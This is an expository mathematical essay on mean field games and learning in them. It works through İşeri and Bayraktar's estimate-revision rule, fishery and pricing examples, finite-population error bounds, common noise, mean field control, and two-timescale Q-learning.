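According to İşeri and Bayraktar, this is the crucial difference between their approach and *fictitious play*, in which players respond to the average of the population's past behaviour. Their formula for fictitious play inserts the averaged candidate into the value, giving J(∑Γ̂(Ξ)Ξ; α̃). Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo, whose version they cite, average the observed flows instead. In the linear model of Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo that makes no difference, but here it does. Suppose the player gives even odds to avoiders and stayers and receives a(0.3 − m²) at the second step, where m is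 the share in state 1:

| What the player averages | Share in state 1 at step 2 | Payoff per unit of a |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 0.32 or 0.80 | −0.071 |
| Flows | 0.56 | −0.014 |
| Candidate populations | 0.53 | +0.019 |

For a player who is unsure which population it faces, only averaging the payoffs gives the expected payoff. Averaging the candidates would be right for a player who is certain that the population is half-and-half. The average flow of 0.56 describes neither situation, but it would still lead to the right choice if the payoff were linear in m.

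All three calculations agree if payoffs depend linearly on the population distribution and if transition probabilities and controls do not depend on it. In a one-step game, they lead to the same decision as long as the part of the payoff affected by the player's own action is linear in the distribution. The two-place game of İşeri and Bayraktar, with payoff 2m² − 4ma + a² + a, is an example. Its m² term changes the payoff of every action equally, so the best action depends only on the average of m. Averaging payoffs and averaging populations therefore lead to the same action, so this game cannot be used to distinguish them.

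### Watching the population

A player who is unsure about the population can also wait and observe it. İşeri and Bayraktar allow controls to depend on the current population distribution, and one step is enough to tell avoiders from stayers, because the share in state 1 will be either 0.2 or 0.8. In the three-step crowding example, a player who then goes to the emptier state and remains there has an expected cost of 1.04, compared with 1.36 at best without observing the population.

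Looking would be useless if the player knew the population from the start, because it could then calculate every μ_s in advance.

The present distribution is not always enough to forecast the next one. Suppose one candidate's shares start at 0.8 and then go to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, while another's start at 0.8 and go to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Both are at 0.5 at the second step, but a player who remembers the first step can tell whether the share will rise or fall next. İşeri and Bayraktar restrict controls to the present time, state and distribution, so their player could not use that memory. The restriction is standard and harmless when the flow is certain, but it can make the player do worse when the player is unsure which candidate is right.

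### Common noise

Even a player who knows the population exactly cannot predict its flow if there is *common noise*, a random shock that hits all players at once. Suppose everyone is an avoider and, at each step, a storm drives everybody into state 0 with probability 1/4. If the share in state 1 starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.2 in calm weather and to 0 in a storm. After two steps it is 0.32 with probability 9/16, 0.2 with probability 3/16 and 0 with probability 1/4. To value a control, the player must then average over the possible storms as well as over the candidates.

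Storms also make it harder to identify the population. If storms blow stayers away too, state 1 is empty after a storm whether the population consists of avoiders or stayers, so the player has to wait for the next calm step to see if anyone returns. Even then, the player has to keep watching, because each new shock from the common noise can move the crowd again. Without common noise, it could stop at that point.

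*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) accordingly makes both the population distributions and the controls depend on the noise. One way to do this is to give the player a separate instruction for every history of shocks. With two possible shocks per step and fifty steps, however, there are more than a million billion histories. A *population-aware* control avoids this by reacting to the current population distribution, which already contains the effects of past shocks. (The *master equation* describes the value as a function of that distribution.)

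The current population distribution is enough for a forecast if each shock is independent of the previous ones. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) uses shocks whose probabilities depend on the current shock, as when one stormy day makes another more likely. The current distribution and the current shock then determine the next distribution, so a player who sees only the distribution lacks some of the information needed to forecast it.

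Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, tested how much a player loses by not watching the population. They first computed an approximate equilibrium in which players react to the population distribution, and treated its control as the expert. From simulated players who followed the expert, they trained two imitators. One saw only the time and its own state, and the other also saw the population distribution. They measured how well a single imitator did among experts, and how exploitable the imitator's control was, meaning how much one player could gain by switching if everyone used it. They ran each setting five times in three environments:

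- In a two-state game, players prefer the emptier state, but a common force sometimes overrides their choices. Starting from an even split, a strong shock towards state 1 can put most of the population there at once.
- In the Beach Bar game, players on a ring of 20 positions want to be near the bar but away from crowds, and they lose interest in the bar when more than 10% of the population is at it. Shocks move everyone at a given position by up to five places, independently for each position. A game lasts 50 steps.
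- In the Night Clubs game, players like company and want to be near one of two clubs. When more than 10% of the population is at a club, the music stops and they turn to the other one. Shocks move the players at two neighbouring positions together, and a game lasts 30 steps.

Lambrecht and Laurière report that the population-aware imitator did better in all three, although its payoff advantage was less clear in the Night Clubs game. When they varied the population distribution but held the player's own state fixed, the expert changed its action and the population-aware imitator followed. The other imitator had learned roughly the average of the expert's actions, so at the beach, for instance, it behaved the same whether or not the bar was crowded.

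In the two-state game, the advantage cannot literally hold in all the settings they tried, although they describe it that way. At one end of their range, the common force overrides every choice, so all controls earn the same. At the other end, there is no common noise, so a player gains nothing from watching a flow that it could have predicted.

The comparison probably also overstates how much a player loses by not observing the population. The expert reacts to the population, so an imitator that cannot observe it will copy the expert badly. Such a player might do better than averaging the expert's actions. A fairer test would let it optimise its own control against the random flow instead of imitating the expert.

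Lambrecht and Laurière's theoretical results suggest why a control can look good for one player and still be a poor equilibrium. If one imitator among experts makes small mistakes, the population flow doesn't change, and they prove that the imitator's loss is at most proportional to the average size of the mistakes times the square of the number of steps. If everyone imitates, the mistakes change the flow, players react to the changed flow, and the next distribution may be even further off. In that case, their bound on exploitability in terms of the same mistakes grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual losses may be much smaller.

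## When may the player ignore its own effect on the population?

The representative player works out the population flow before choosing its control. This order makes sense only if the choice doesn't change the flow. With finitely many players, the choice always changes the flow at least slightly, and in some games the change is large.

### Insignificant and identical

In the general framework of İşeri and Bayraktar, a player's estimate of the others depends on its own control. For each control α that the player might adopt, Γ̂(α) is a probability distribution over the controls β of everybody else, and the value of α is

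$$J(\alpha)=\int J(\beta;\alpha)\,\hat\Gamma(\alpha;d\beta).$$

Here α matters twice. It affects the player's payoff directly, and it affects what the others are likely to do.

The second effect is absent from the stated mean field game, where Γ̂(α) = Γ̂(α′) for any two controls α and α′. İşeri and Bayraktar justify this by saying that the representative player is insignificant in the population, so we can call this the *insignificance assumption*. The player still looks for its best control, but its choice does not affect the population.

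The player also assumes that the others reason as it does, since it has no other way of guessing what they will do. This seems to contradict the premise that it can ignore its own effect on the population. If everybody reaches the same conclusion as the player, then it cannot change its mind without everybody else changing theirs, so it seems to affect the whole population.

The player can hold the population fixed and also use its own choice to infer what the others do, because it does these at different times. While it compares controls, it holds the population fixed and works out what a single player would gain from each. It infers that the others have probably found the same best control only after it has found that control itself. Similarly, two people who do the same sum will usually get the same answer, but if one of them deliberately writes down a different number, the other's answer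 doesn't change.

A player who relied on the similarity while comparing controls would set Γ̂(α) to "everyone uses α" and maximise J(α; α). This is a different problem and usually has a different solution.

### A fishery

Suppose many boats share a fishing ground. Each boat chooses an effort a between 0 and 1. If the average effort is m, each unit of effort brings in a catch of 1 − m, because fish become scarcer as the boats fish harder. A boat's payoff is therefore a(1 − m).

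A boat that takes m as given should fish as hard as it can whenever m is below 1. When all boats do so, m rises to 1 and nobody catches anything. This is the only mean field equilibrium. At m = 1 every level of effort earns nothing, so no boat can improve on a = 1.

Now let there be N boats, each of which takes its own effect into account. If the others all choose b, a boat that chooses a gets

$$a\left(1-\frac{(N-1)\,b+a}{N}\right).$$

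A boat's payoff is highest when (N − 1)b + 2a = N. If all boats make the same choice, a = b = N/(N + 1). A planner who chooses one effort for every boat maximises a(1 − a) by picking a = ½, which gives each boat a payoff of ¼.

If all N boats use the mean field answer, a = 1, one boat can gain at most 1/(4N) by changing its effort. If it cuts its effort to a, the average falls to 1 − (1 − a)/N and the boat earns a(1 − a)/N, which is largest at a = ½.

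| Number of boats | Effort when each counts its own effect | Payoff per boat | Most that one boat can gain if all choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 0.0025 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is also the planner's solution, since a single boat bears all the consequences of its own effort.

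One formula covers every row. Suppose a boat expects a share λ of total effort to move together with its own. It then maximises

$$a\big(1-(1-\lambda)\,m-\lambda a\big),$$

and if all boats do this, they end up at a = 1/(1 + λ). An insignificant boat has λ = 0 and chooses 1. One of N boats that counts only its own effort has λ = 1/N, which gives N/(N + 1). The planner has λ = 1 and chooses ½.

### How large is the error in a finite game?

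A set of controls is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. In the fishery, a = 1 for everybody is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/(4N). A mean field equilibrium approximates a finite game only in this fairly weak sense. Ten boats that account for their own effects earn 0.083 each, while ten boats at the mean field equilibrium earn nothing, even though none can gain more than 0.025 by switching alone. This gain is also small only in absolute terms. As N grows, the payoff in the exact equilibrium shrinks at the same rate, so the possible gain is always more than a quarter of that payoff.

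The general error bounds given earlier, of order 1/√N, are much larger than 1/(4N). The fishery has no randomness, so its only error comes from the player's own effect on the population. In most games, randomness in the other players' outcomes causes more error than this effect does. Suppose N players are assigned to one of two places by fair coins, and each may place a bet b, between 0 and 1, that pays b times the distance of the actual share m from one half. In an infinite population m is exactly one half, so the bet pays nothing and b = 0 is as good as any other choice. With N players, a bet of 1 earns about 0.40/√N more on average than a bet of 0, or 0.04 for a hundred players. The player's bet does not affect where anybody goes, so all of this error comes from treating m as fixed at one half when it is random.

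If the bet paid b(m − ½)² instead, it would earn only 1/(4N), because squaring shrinks small deviations. The general bounds have to allow for the worse case. They require payoffs and transition probabilities to be *Lipschitz* in the population distribution, meaning that a change in the distribution alters them by at most a fixed multiple of its size. The absolute distance meets this condition despite its kink at one half, but a payoff that jumps when the crowd passes some threshold does not.

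Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, prove a bound for games with finitely many states, actions and steps, Lipschitz payoffs and transitions, and players who may start in different states. For identical players, the finite-size error is at most a constant times √(SA/N), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and N the number of players. The constant grows with the largest possible payoff and also depends on the horizon and on how strongly players react to the crowd. With 100 states and 10 actions, √(SA/N) is below 1 only when there are more than a thousand players. Like the results of Iseri and Zhang for players with different controls, the bound limits only the average gain.

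A more recent theorem, in *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction* (Souganidis, Xu and Zariphopoulou, 2026), applies to players who are each trying to learn whether a hidden quantity is 0 or 1, for instance whether a new product is bad or good. Each player watches a noisy signal and then commits to an answer. It is penalized for the time it spends watching and for a wrong answer. How informative the signal is depends on how many others have already stopped and what they decided, much as the value of product reviews depends on who has bought the product so far.

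Souganidis and colleagues prove that if N players all use the mean field equilibrium rule, none can lower its expected cost by more than C/√(N − 1). The constant C is the same for every N, player and initial belief. They assume that the players draw their initial beliefs independently from one distribution, that each player has independent noise, and that signals and costs are Lipschitz in the population's record.

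The player's own effect does not contribute to this error, because a player influences the others only by stopping, after which it incurs no more costs. The error comes from random variation in when the others stop. The theorem simplifies this variation by assuming that the others' beliefs develop as if the population followed the equilibrium flow exactly, which makes their stopping times independent. In an actual group of N players, a few early exits would change the signal for everyone still watching and might lead to more exits, but the bound does not include this feedback.

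### When a change of control moves everybody

The planner's problem is called *mean field control*. It has the same states, transitions and payoffs as the mean field game, but the planner chooses one control for the whole population and maximises J(α; α), so changing the control also changes the flow. Garrido-Merchán describes it as a one-person decision problem in which the state is the population distribution and the action is a control for everyone. Its solution matches the equilibrium of the game only in degenerate cases, such as when the players do not affect one another.

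In the fishery, a boat that raises its effort slightly gains 1 − m per unit of extra effort. The planner also subtracts a, the loss to all the other boats, and so stops raising effort when 1 − m − a = 0. The same kind of term appears in longer games. In a congestion example from *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (2026), the planner's equation for the value of a state has an extra penalty that grows with the share of players there. As a result, the planner moves players out of a crowded starting state sooner than they would leave on their own.

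The two solutions can even point in opposite directions. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, study traders who hold shares in one company and pay a cost for holding them and another for trading fast. The share price rises when the average trader buys and falls when the average trader sells. In the game, each trader takes the price movement as given and sells. With the parameters that Angiuli and colleagues use, their formulas imply that the average holding falls from 0.5 to about 0.11 by the end of the day. Under the planner it rises to about 2.6, because when everyone buys, the price goes up and all the traders are richer on paper. (The planner here cares only about these traders, and somebody else may end up paying for their gains.)

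### Which solution does a learner find?

A learner can arrive at either solution by accident. Angiuli and colleagues wrote a program that simulates one player who does not know the rules. The program estimates the value of every action in every state at every date, which it stores in a table, as in Q-learning. It also estimates the population distribution, using the player's own states and actions as samples. At each step it moves both estimates part of the way towards the latest observation, at two different rates.

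The program approaches the equilibrium of the game if the population estimate changes slowly, because the values have time to settle while the estimate is nearly fixed. If the estimate changes quickly, the population appears to respond to whatever the player does, and the program approaches the planner's solution instead.

Angiuli and colleagues tested this on a problem with three dates, in which players divide their wealth between consumption and investment, and investment becomes less productive as the average player invests more. Each learning rate was one over a growing count raised to some power, so a larger exponent makes learning slow down sooner. Exponents of 0.55 for the values and 0.85 for the population led to the game's solution, while exponents of 0.7 and 0.05 led to the planner's. After 10,000 rounds, one new observation moves the population estimate 0.04% of the way towards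 it in the first case and 63% in the second. They averaged the results over ten runs and compared them with an exact solution of the game and a numerical solution of the planner's problem.

*Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (2024) instead uses constant rates over 140,000 rounds. For the game, the rate is 0.02 for the values and 0.0001 for the population, so the values change 200 times as fast. For the planner's problem, the rate is 0.0001 for the values and 0.5 for the population, so the population changes 5,000 times as fast.

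The fishery shows why the rate matters, and also why a fast rate may not be enough. Suppose a boat keeps one estimate of average effort and moves it a fraction r towards its own latest effort before it sees its payoff, as the program does. If the boat usually chooses m and tries a for once, it observes

$$a\big(1-(1-r)\,m-ra\big).$$

This is the earlier formula with λ = r, so a boat that experiments only rarely settles at 1/(1 + r). That is almost 1 when r is tiny and two thirds when r = 0.5, and it equals the planner's ½ only if r = 1. *Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (2023) gives the remedy, which is to keep a separate population estimate for each combination of state and action when solving the planner's problem. The boat then has a record, for each effort a, of what happens when everybody chooses a, so it can compare a(1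 − a) across efforts.

The convergence proofs cover only some games. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025), for example, extends the method to continuous states by updating the population, the values and the control at three different speeds, but its proof requires the learning equations to converge to the same point from every starting position. This excludes games with several stable equilibria.

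İşeri and Bayraktar's player could have the same confusion, because its observations of the population are copies of its own conclusions. It avoids this by optimising fully against a fixed Γ̂ before revising Γ̂.

### Large players and different players

Even in a large population, a player that makes up a large share of it cannot ignore its own effect. Suppose a single owner controls 20% of the boats in the fishery, and the rest are independent and tiny. The independent boats still choose a = 1. If the owner's boats choose a, the catch per unit of effort is 0.2(1 − a), so the owner does best with a = ½ and earns 0.05 per boat. The independent boats earn 0.1 each, twice as much, because they fish at full effort while the owner's boats fish at half. If the owner ignored its own effect, it would also choose a = 1, and everybody would catch nothing. Splitting the independent boats into a million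 smaller ones would not change these numbers. Those boats may ignore their own effects, but they have to forecast the owner's choice separately.

Differences between players cause an error that does not shrink as the population grows. Suppose half the boats pay nothing for fuel and the other half pay ½ per unit of effort, so their payoffs are a(1 − m) and a(½ − m), where a is a boat's own effort and m is the fleet's average effort. A model with one representative boat uses the average fuel cost of ¼ and has an equilibrium effort of ¾. If all boats followed it, those with free fuel could each gain 0.0625 by fishing at full effort, and the others could each gain 0.1875 by staying in port. The average gain is 0.125, whether there are a hundred boats or a billion. At the true equilibrium, the boats with free fuel fish at full effort and the others stay in port, so the average effort is ½ rather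 than ¾.

Cont and Hu's bound has a separate term for this error. They apply it to firms that make the same product and differ only in what they pay for raw material. Putting all firms into one group leaves an error proportional to

$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;|c-c'|,$$

where q is the share of firms with cost c and the others have cost c′. Dividing them into two groups removes this error, but each group is smaller, so the finite-size bound becomes up to 1.41 times as large. Since only the finite-size part shrinks with N, the two-group model has the better bound once N exceeds a threshold N*, which is proportional to

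$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)\,(c-c')^2}.$$

Halving the difference in costs makes N* four times as large.

Cont and Hu conclude that the representative-firm model is less accurate above N*. However, they compare upper bounds on the two models' errors, and the model with the smaller bound need not have the smaller error. Their ranking is still plausible for very large N, where the finite-size error is negligible in both models. N* gives little numerical guidance for a particular market because it contains an unspecified constant from their theorem.

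Differences in players' transition probabilities loosen the bound more than differences in their payoffs. The bound takes a kind of average of the payoff differences over the players, but it adds up the differences in transition probabilities, because every player who moves differently shifts the distribution that all the others face. If each of a thousand players differs from the group's transition probabilities by 0.001, the sum is 1.

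Players may also care about each other. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025) write in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* that people are especially likely to overuse a shared resource when each thinks their own influence is negligible. They add that many real communities avoid overuse, citing Elinor Ostrom's work on local rules and mutual restraint. In these communities, each user of the resource has about as little influence as the mean field game assumes, but the equilibrium still wrongly predicts overuse.

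Dayanıklı and Laurière offer two alternatives. In one, every player gives some weight to what would happen if everybody acted as it does. In the fishery, this gives the same formula, a = 1/(1 + λ), but λ now measures altruism, so players with λ = 1/2 choose a = 2/3. In the other, some players cooperate fully and the rest are selfish. A bloc of cooperating boats that maximises its members' average catch behaves like the large owner, and the selfish boats again earn twice as much. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove for both models that the mean field solution is an approximate equilibrium when there are enough players.

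### Pricing algorithms

Software that sets prices can violate the insignificance assumption by learning. İşeri and Bayraktar describe two competing firms whose algorithms observe each other's prices. If each algorithm learns that the rival's price tends to move in the same direction as its own, both can quickly settle at high prices. İşeri and Bayraktar call this cooperation because they define the term by whether behaviour settles down, though the firms remain rivals under the rules of the game.

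Suppose a firm that charges p sells 1 − p + p′/2 units when its rival charges p′, and that production costs nothing. If each firm treats the other's price as fixed, both charge 0.67 and earn 0.444. If each expects the other to match half of any price change, both charge 0.80 and earn 0.48. If each expects a full match, both charge 1 and earn 0.50, the most each can earn when their prices are equal. Firms whose estimate Γ̂(α) rises with α can therefore charge more than 0.67 without any agreement between them.

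That estimate can be wrong about cause and effect and still be profitable. Two algorithms that are both raising their prices will record a strong correlation even if neither is reacting to the other. The same mistake can occur in a large market. If a million identical learners all adjust at the same time, each learner's price moves in step with the average, and a learner that relied on this record would wrongly infer that its own price moves the average. It could discover the mistake by occasionally changing its price at random, because the average would not follow. So even when a player's effect on the population is insignificant, observation alone may not reveal this. İşeri and Bayraktar's mean field player avoids the problem because the model builds this insignificance into Γ̂ from the start.

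### Comparison with correlated equilibrium

Players' controls can also be related because the players all receive advice from the same source. In a *correlated equilibrium*, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced, a mediator draws a combination of controls from a known distribution ρ and tells each player privately which control to use. No player can gain by disobeying after hearing its advice. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires only that no player can gain by committing to a fixed control before hearing the advice.

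İşeri and Bayraktar compare these with the optimality condition of their *uncertain equilibrium*, which requires a player to do nearly the best it can by its own estimates. For each concept they write down the best payoff that a player could get by choosing its own control α̃:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{correlated:}\quad &\int \sup_{\tilde\alpha}\int J(\beta;\tilde\alpha)\,\rho(d\beta\mid\alpha)\,\rho(d\alpha)\\
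\text{coarse correlated:}\quad &\sup_{\tilde\alpha}\int\!\!\int J(\beta;\tilde\alpha)\,\rho(d\beta\mid\alpha)\,\rho(d\alpha)\\
\text{uncertain:}\quad &\int \sup_{\tilde\alpha}\int J_\omega(\beta;\tilde\alpha)\,\hat\Gamma(\tilde\alpha;d\beta)\,\hat{\mathbb P}(d\omega)
\end{aligned}$$

Here α is the advice, β is what the others do, and "sup" marks when the player chooses. In the first line the player chooses after hearing α, and in the second line before hearing it. The third line has no mediator. The player draws one sample ω of what the outcomes might be worth to it, as in Thompson sampling, and then chooses. It also expects its choice to change the others' behaviour, since Γ̂ depends on α̃. İşeri and Bayraktar consider this the key difference, because in the first two lines a player who disobeys leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged.

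In the stated mean field game, Γ̂ is constant and the payoffs are certain, so the third line reduces to

$$\sup_{\tilde\alpha}\int J(\beta;\tilde\alpha)\,\hat\Gamma(d\beta).$$

This has the same form as the coarse correlated condition, and as the correlated condition if a player's advice contains no information about the others. Under the insignificance assumption, the concepts therefore differ in where the probabilities come from and in whether the player's own control is evidence about the population.

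That last point can still matter a great deal. Take the game with two places in which a player's payoff is minus the share of the population in its own place. Let a mediator toss one coin and send everybody to the same place, or toss a separate coin for each player:

| | One coin for everybody | A separate coin for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from obeying | −1 | −½ |
| Best payoff after hearing the advice | 0 | −½ |
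| Best payoff from committing in advance | −½ | −½ |

When each player has a separate coin, nobody can gain by disobeying, and both conditions hold. Both fail when all players share one coin, because a player who hears "place 0" knows that everyone else has heard it too and goes to place 1 instead.

Suppose İşeri and Bayraktar's player has the estimate that corresponds to the single coin, with probability one half that everyone goes to place 0 and one half that everyone goes to place 1. It expects −½ in either place, so any choice is optimal by its own estimate. It believes that all players will do the same thing, but it does not treat its own choice as evidence of what that will be. If all players act on this estimate and choose place 0, each gets −1.

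One of İşeri and Bayraktar's objections to the standard theory of learning in games does not apply when each player has a negligible effect on the population. That theory often measures *regret*, the additional payoff that a player would have earned by acting differently in past rounds if the others' actions had stayed the same. If every player's average regret, suitably defined, shrinks to zero, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium. İşeri and Bayraktar object that if the player had acted differently, the others would have changed their later actions. This is a serious problem for two firms that watch each other's prices, but a single boat among a million can calculate its regret from the record, because the other boats would have fished just as hard whatever it had done.

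## What happens when the player keeps revising its estimate by its own reasoning?

The player in the stated mean field game can revise its estimate only by its own reasoning, whereas a boat owner can look back over past seasons. İşeri and Bayraktar write this reasoning as an explicit rule and apply it to two one-step games.

### The update rule

The player begins by imagining that everyone uses some control ⁰α, so its first population estimate puts probability 1 on that candidate population. Write ⁿΓ̂ for the estimate after n revisions. The next revision has four steps:

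1. The player computes the population flow for each candidate to which ⁿΓ̂ gives some probability.
2. It computes what each of its own controls would earn against each flow, and averages these payoffs using ⁿΓ̂.
3. It picks a control ⁿ⁺¹α with the highest average.
4. It gives a weight c, between 0 and 1, to the candidate "everyone uses ⁿ⁺¹α" and multiplies all the old probabilities by 1 − c.

As a formula,

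$${}^{n+1}\hat\Gamma=c\,\delta_{\text{everyone uses }{}^{n+1}\alpha}+(1-c)\;{}^{n}\hat\Gamma,$$

where δ means that the whole weight c goes to a single candidate.

İşeri and Bayraktar call the successive estimates "observations", although the player deduces them from symmetry and never sees anybody.

The weight c is harder to justify than the rest. A player who was certain that the others are identical, and exactly as far along in their reasoning, would set c = 1 and keep only its latest response. A smaller c expresses some doubt, but İşeri and Bayraktar do not derive its value. One can read it as doubt about how far the others have got. After many revisions, the latest response has weight c, the one before it c(1 − c), the one before that c(1 − c)², and so on. A player would have this estimate if it thought the others were k steps behind it in the same chain of reasoning with probability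 c(1 − c)ᵏ. With c = 0.2, it would think the others were on average four steps behind.

### An estimate that swings around one half

Example 1 is the game with two places and the payoff 2m² − 4ma + a² + a. Its only equilibrium is the relaxed one, in which half the players choose 0 and half choose 1.

A learning player doesn't know m, but its best action depends only on q, the share it expects on average. It goes to place 1 if q is below one half and to place 0 if q is above one half, and the two places are equally good at exactly one half. Each revision moves q towards 1 or towards 0:

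$$q_{n+1}=\begin{cases}(1-c)\,q_n+c & \text{if } q_n<\tfrac12,\\ (1-c)\,q_n & \text{if } q_n>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Suppose c = 0.2 and the player starts by expecting everyone to go to place 0. The expected share at place 1 rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and 0.590. Place 1 now looks too crowded, so the player switches to place 0 and the expected share drops to 0.472. That makes place 1 attractive again, and the player keeps switching between the two.

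The swings do not die out. They approach a cycle between a low value ℓ and a high value h, where each leads to the other: h = (1 − c)ℓ + c and ℓ = (1 − c)h. Solving the two equations gives

$$\ell=\frac{1-c}{2-c},\qquad h=\frac{1}{2-c},$$

or 0.444 and 0.556 for c = 0.2. The same happens for every c strictly between 0 and 1. A value that has just crossed one half from below is less than (1 + c)/2, so the next revision takes it to less than (1 − c²)/2, which is below one half again. By symmetry, a value that has just crossed from above goes straight back up. From then on each revision shrinks the distance to the cycle by the factor 1 − c.

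A small c makes the cycle narrow but slow to reach. With c = 0.01, the cycle's two values are 0.497 and 0.503, and a player whose estimate starts at 0 makes 69 revisions before first changing its mind.

The weight can also shrink over time. İşeri and Bayraktar remark that a suitable choice of weights makes the estimate converge exactly, and warn in a footnote that weights which shrink too fast leave the player stuck. Here are three choices, all starting from q = 0, with ties going to place 1:

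| Weight at the n-th revision | Expected share after revisions 1 to 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200, 0.360, 0.488, 0.590, 0.472 | alternates between 0.444 and 0.556 |
| 1/(n + 1) | 0.500, 0.667, 0.500, 0.600, 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … | 0.250, 0.344, 0.385, 0.404, 0.413 | 0.422 |

With weights 1/(n + 1), the expected share is the plain average of the initial guess and all the responses so far. New responses move it less and less, so it overshoots one half by less and less. But the sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … is infinite, so the remaining steps can always bring the expected share back to one half, however far away it is.

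The weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to only one half, so the initial guess always keeps a probability of at least ¾ · ⅞ · 15/16 · …, or about 0.58. A player who begins with "everyone goes to place 0" will therefore never expect more than about 42% of the population in place 1, and will always go there. A player who begins with the opposite guess will always go to place 0, even though both reason correctly from their initial guesses.

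With weights 1/(n + 1), the player's estimate converges to even odds, but the player keeps switching places because a tiny excess on either side is enough to reverse the best response.

### When the choice does settle

Suppose that c is constant and the player's choice converges to some control α*. The weight of all earlier responses then fades, and the estimate approaches certainty that everyone uses α*. If payoffs vary continuously, α* must be a best response to itself, so everyone using α* is a mean field equilibrium. Example 1 has no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same control, so the player's choice cannot converge there, however the player breaks ties.

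The estimate can settle in games where the best response changes gradually. Suppose the payoff is a(1.25 − 1.5m) − a²/2. The best action is then 1.25 − 1.5q, where q is the player's expected value of m, and in equilibrium everyone chooses one half. If the player replaces its estimate with its latest response each time, a guess of 0.4 becomes 0.65, then 0.275, then 0.8375, moving further from one half with each revision. If it instead moves the expected share only a fraction c = 0.2 of the way toward its latest response, the share goes from 0.4 to 0.45 and then 0.475, and the error halves each time. The estimate ends up concentrated on everyone choosing one half, which is what the player and any copies of it would then do.

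Laurière and colleagues describe the same contrast in the wider literature. Repeated best responses usually oscillate, and many games don't meet the conditions that would prevent this, such as very weak interactions or a very short horizon. Damping with a constant weight stops the oscillation in some of these games, but no constant weight can stop it in Example 1, because the best response there jumps from 1 to 0.

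### A game without any equilibrium

In Example 2, a player chooses a position a between 0 and 1. The player receives a if the average position of the population is at most one half, and loses a if the average is higher. Similarly, a government might pay firms in proportion to the solar panels they install while the average firm has covered at most half its roof, and charge them at the same rate once the average is higher.

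If the average is at most one half, every firm should choose 1, which would make the average 1. If the average is above one half, every firm should choose 0, which would make the average 0. Splitting the firms evenly between 0 and 1 doesn't give an equilibrium either, because the average is then exactly one half, the government still pays, and every firm at 0 could gain 1 by switching to 1. The game therefore has no relaxed equilibrium. It has no good approximate one either, because whatever the firms do, the average firm could gain at least one half by switching.

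The learning player has no such trouble. Suppose it gives probability w to "everyone chooses 1" and 1 − w to "everyone chooses 0". It then expects

$$(1-w)\,a-w\,a=(1-2w)\,a,$$

so it should choose 1 if w is below one half and 0 if w is above one half, and at even odds every action is equally good.

The player is indifferent because it averages over two extreme populations, one in which the action's payoff is a and one in which it is −a. No actual population could make it indifferent, since the payoff is always one of these two values. The payoff jumps at an average of one half, and both candidates are far from that. As w rises from 0 to 1, the expected payoff falls smoothly from a to −a, passing through zero.

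İşeri and Bayraktar's conclusion that the rule behaves exactly as in Example 1 holds in the long run, but the initial guess can make a difference at first. The player's choice depends on the expected share in Example 1 and on the probability that the average exceeds one half in Example 2. Suppose c = 0.2 and the player first guesses that everyone chooses 0.4. After one revision it gives this guess a probability of 0.8 and "everyone chooses 1" a probability of 0.2. The expected share is then 0.52, so in Example 1 it would choose 0. In Example 2 it would choose 1, because it still sees an 80% chance that the average is below one half. After twenty revisions the initial guess has a weight of about 1%, and the two games give the same cycle.

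### Uncertain equilibrium

Since the player's choices need not converge, İşeri and Bayraktar define a solution that doesn't require them to. Let ⁿJ be the expected payoff under the estimate ⁿΓ̂, ⁿπ̂ the control that the player chooses, ⁿΥ its resulting behaviour, and d some measure of the distance between behaviours. A behaviour Υ* is an (ε, δ)-*uncertain equilibrium* if the following hold for every initial guess ⁰α:

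$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\Big(\sup_{\tilde\alpha}{}^{n}J(\tilde\alpha)-{}^{n}J({}^{n}\hat\pi)\Big)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \liminf_{n\to\infty}\,d(\Upsilon^*,{}^{n}\Upsilon)\le\delta.$$

The inequality with ε is an optimality condition, meaning that in the long run the player always comes within about ε of the best payoff it thinks possible. The inequality with δ is a recurrence condition, meaning that however long the player has been revising, it will again come as close to Υ* as δ allows.

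Both examples satisfy the optimality condition with ε = 0, because the player computes its best response exactly. With a constant c, it returns to place 0 and to place 1 infinitely often from every initial guess. "Go to place 0" and "go to place 1" are therefore both uncertain equilibria, with δ = 0. With the weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, neither of them is, because the place where the player gets stuck depends on the initial guess. (The tolerance δ has to be small for the definition to mean much. At δ = ½, the action a = ½ would also qualify in Example 1, although it is never a best response there.)

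İşeri and Bayraktar accept recurrence instead of convergence because, they argue, players who really compete do not want to settle down. In their example, two players move between two states, and one tries to catch the other. At equilibrium, both choose each state with probability one half and earn nothing on average. An evader who wants more might appear in state 1 unusually often, wait for the pursuer to follow, and then switch. Convergence would end this contest, so İşeri and Bayraktar count players whose behaviour settles down as cooperating.

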